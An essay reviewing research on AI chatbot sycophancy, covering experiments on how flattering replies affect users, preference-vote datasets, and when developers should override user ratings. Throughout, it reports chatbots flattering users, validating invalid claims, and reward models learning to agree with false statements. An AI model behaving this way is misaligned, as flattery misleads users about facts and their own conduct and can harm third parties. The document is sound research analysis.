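Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice about a quarrel. In some experiments, participants imagined a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing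 to apologize or make amends. According to a 2025 preprint by the same team, they also rated its answers 9% higher on average and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Participants described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other one, which suggests that some of them mistook flattery for an independent opinion. If they wanted an outside view and thought they were getting one, their high ratings rested on a misunderstanding, which is a good reason to discount those ratings.

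But the other chatbot was biased too. In the experiment with real conflicts, the researchers had instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people who called it objective were also mistaken. The difference in ratings may show that people like flattery, or that they dislike a chatbot that condemns them whatever they have done. No one established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

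In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one AI model four sets of instructions, including one that made it an ordinary chatbot for comparison. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with it or got its feedback on emails they had written. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy first while staying respectful. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, this version was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Participants still found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

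The participants had little chance to notice differences in accuracy, so what looks like a preference against accuracy may simply be dislike of the objective version's manner. They were discussing questions with no correct answer, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard, and their emails ended up about equally good with every version. The two sycophantic versions were not rated significantly higher than the ordinary one, although with roughly 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference.

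A larger experiment found that a chatbot can be more flattering than people like. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and donations, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot already favored whatever the user was inclined to do. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

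The standard chatbot also did less damage than experts had feared. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% expected it to push people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought their decisions closer together. It also made answers somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, much as they would with a salesperson's praise. Consistent with this, the chatbot narrowed the gap between decisions more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

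Some people also choose flattery after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, so they don't seem to have confused comfort with good advice. But they couldn't have learned about the effect in the study's title from a few short conversations, because it appears only over time.

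"Flattery" also covers more than one behavior. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds that people tend to like a chatbot's excitement but not its obsequiousness. A correction that removed both would take away something users value.

### Agreement that is deserved

Before correcting votes for flattery, a developer should check how much voters favor it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public sets of human votes. An AI grader scored how strongly each answer agreed with the user and judged whether the user's claim was valid. It matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often voters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

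| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in two of the datasets it is stronger for valid claims than for invalid moral ones. Voters who prefer a chatbot that confirms a true statement aren't biased. Only the Chatbot Arena votes strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims. Some of these figures may be based on little more than 100 comparisons.

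Penalizing all agreement would penalize models for confirming true claims. A developer could instead discount votes for responses that agree with the user only when the user's claim is wrong, but someone would have to check the claims.

A reward model can also learn the wrong lesson from sound votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most claims in a dataset are valid, a model can learn to associate reward with agreement in general. It would then agree with false claims too, although no voter had favored that. The developer should fix this by adding examples with false claims, and has no reason to call the voters biased.

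### How much proof to ask for

Overriding a vote helps if the vote was mistaken and does harm if it was sound. Let p be the probability that it was mistaken, G the gain from correcting a mistaken vote and L the loss from overriding a sound one. Overriding is worthwhile on average if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (G + L).

If overriding a sound vote is as bad as leaving a mistaken one alone, the probability that the vote is mistaken has to exceed 50% to justify overriding it. If overriding a sound vote is three times as bad, that probability has to exceed 75%. Bernheim and colleagues favor a high standard for overruling people's free choices, on the classical liberal principle that people should normally run their own lives.

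A failed comprehension check usually doesn't meet this standard. In the riskless tasks, people who had filled in the table incorrectly still chose the larger sum 65% of the time. If a helper had reversed all of those choices, only 35% would have been right. Misunderstanding is a reason to stop treating a choice as evidence of what someone wants, but replacing it with the opposite choice requires much more proof.

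The first argument for correcting flattery is that a developer can't avoid influencing the result, because it decides which clicks to collect and how to weigh them. A company that profits from frequent use has an interest in treating users' approval as a sign that they benefited. Some users also come to regret what they did on a chatbot's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In some, users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The study found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, though many people who regret something never come back to say so.

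In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Regret is better evidence for an override than an expert's disapproval, because it comes from the users themselves. But the study doesn't show that the users who clicked thumbs-up were the ones who had regrets. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could instead reflect people's lasting wish to defer to someone else.

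One argument for deferring to users' judgments is that the people who would override them make mistakes too. Most of the experts in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey were wrong about what a flattering chatbot would do, and a developer acting on their forecast would have been protecting users from an effect that didn't occur. People also want different things from a conversation. Someone who has just lost her job may want comfort today and criticism of her résumé next week. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had 500 million weekly users and that "a single default can't capture every preference". Letting users choose a chatbot's manner would respect these differences, as long as it still tells them the truth about facts.

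Some reasons for overriding a rating have nothing to do with bias. If a chatbot persuades a man that he owes his sister no apology, she may suffer for it, and she never got to rate the answer. A developer can decide to protect her even if the man fully understood the advice and liked it. The developer should then defend the override as a way to protect other people, because calling the man's rating biased would suggest that he had misjudged his own interests.

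Developers could also let users reconsider, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lotteries. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy. One benchmark that Naveed and Fain used gives a chatbot each side's account of the same quarrel and counts how often it tells both people they did nothing wrong. A developer could show a user both replies and ask her to rate hers again. If her rating fell, her own revised judgment would give the developer grounds for discounting the first. If she still preferred the flattering reply, the developer would need a reason other than her lack of information to discount her rating.
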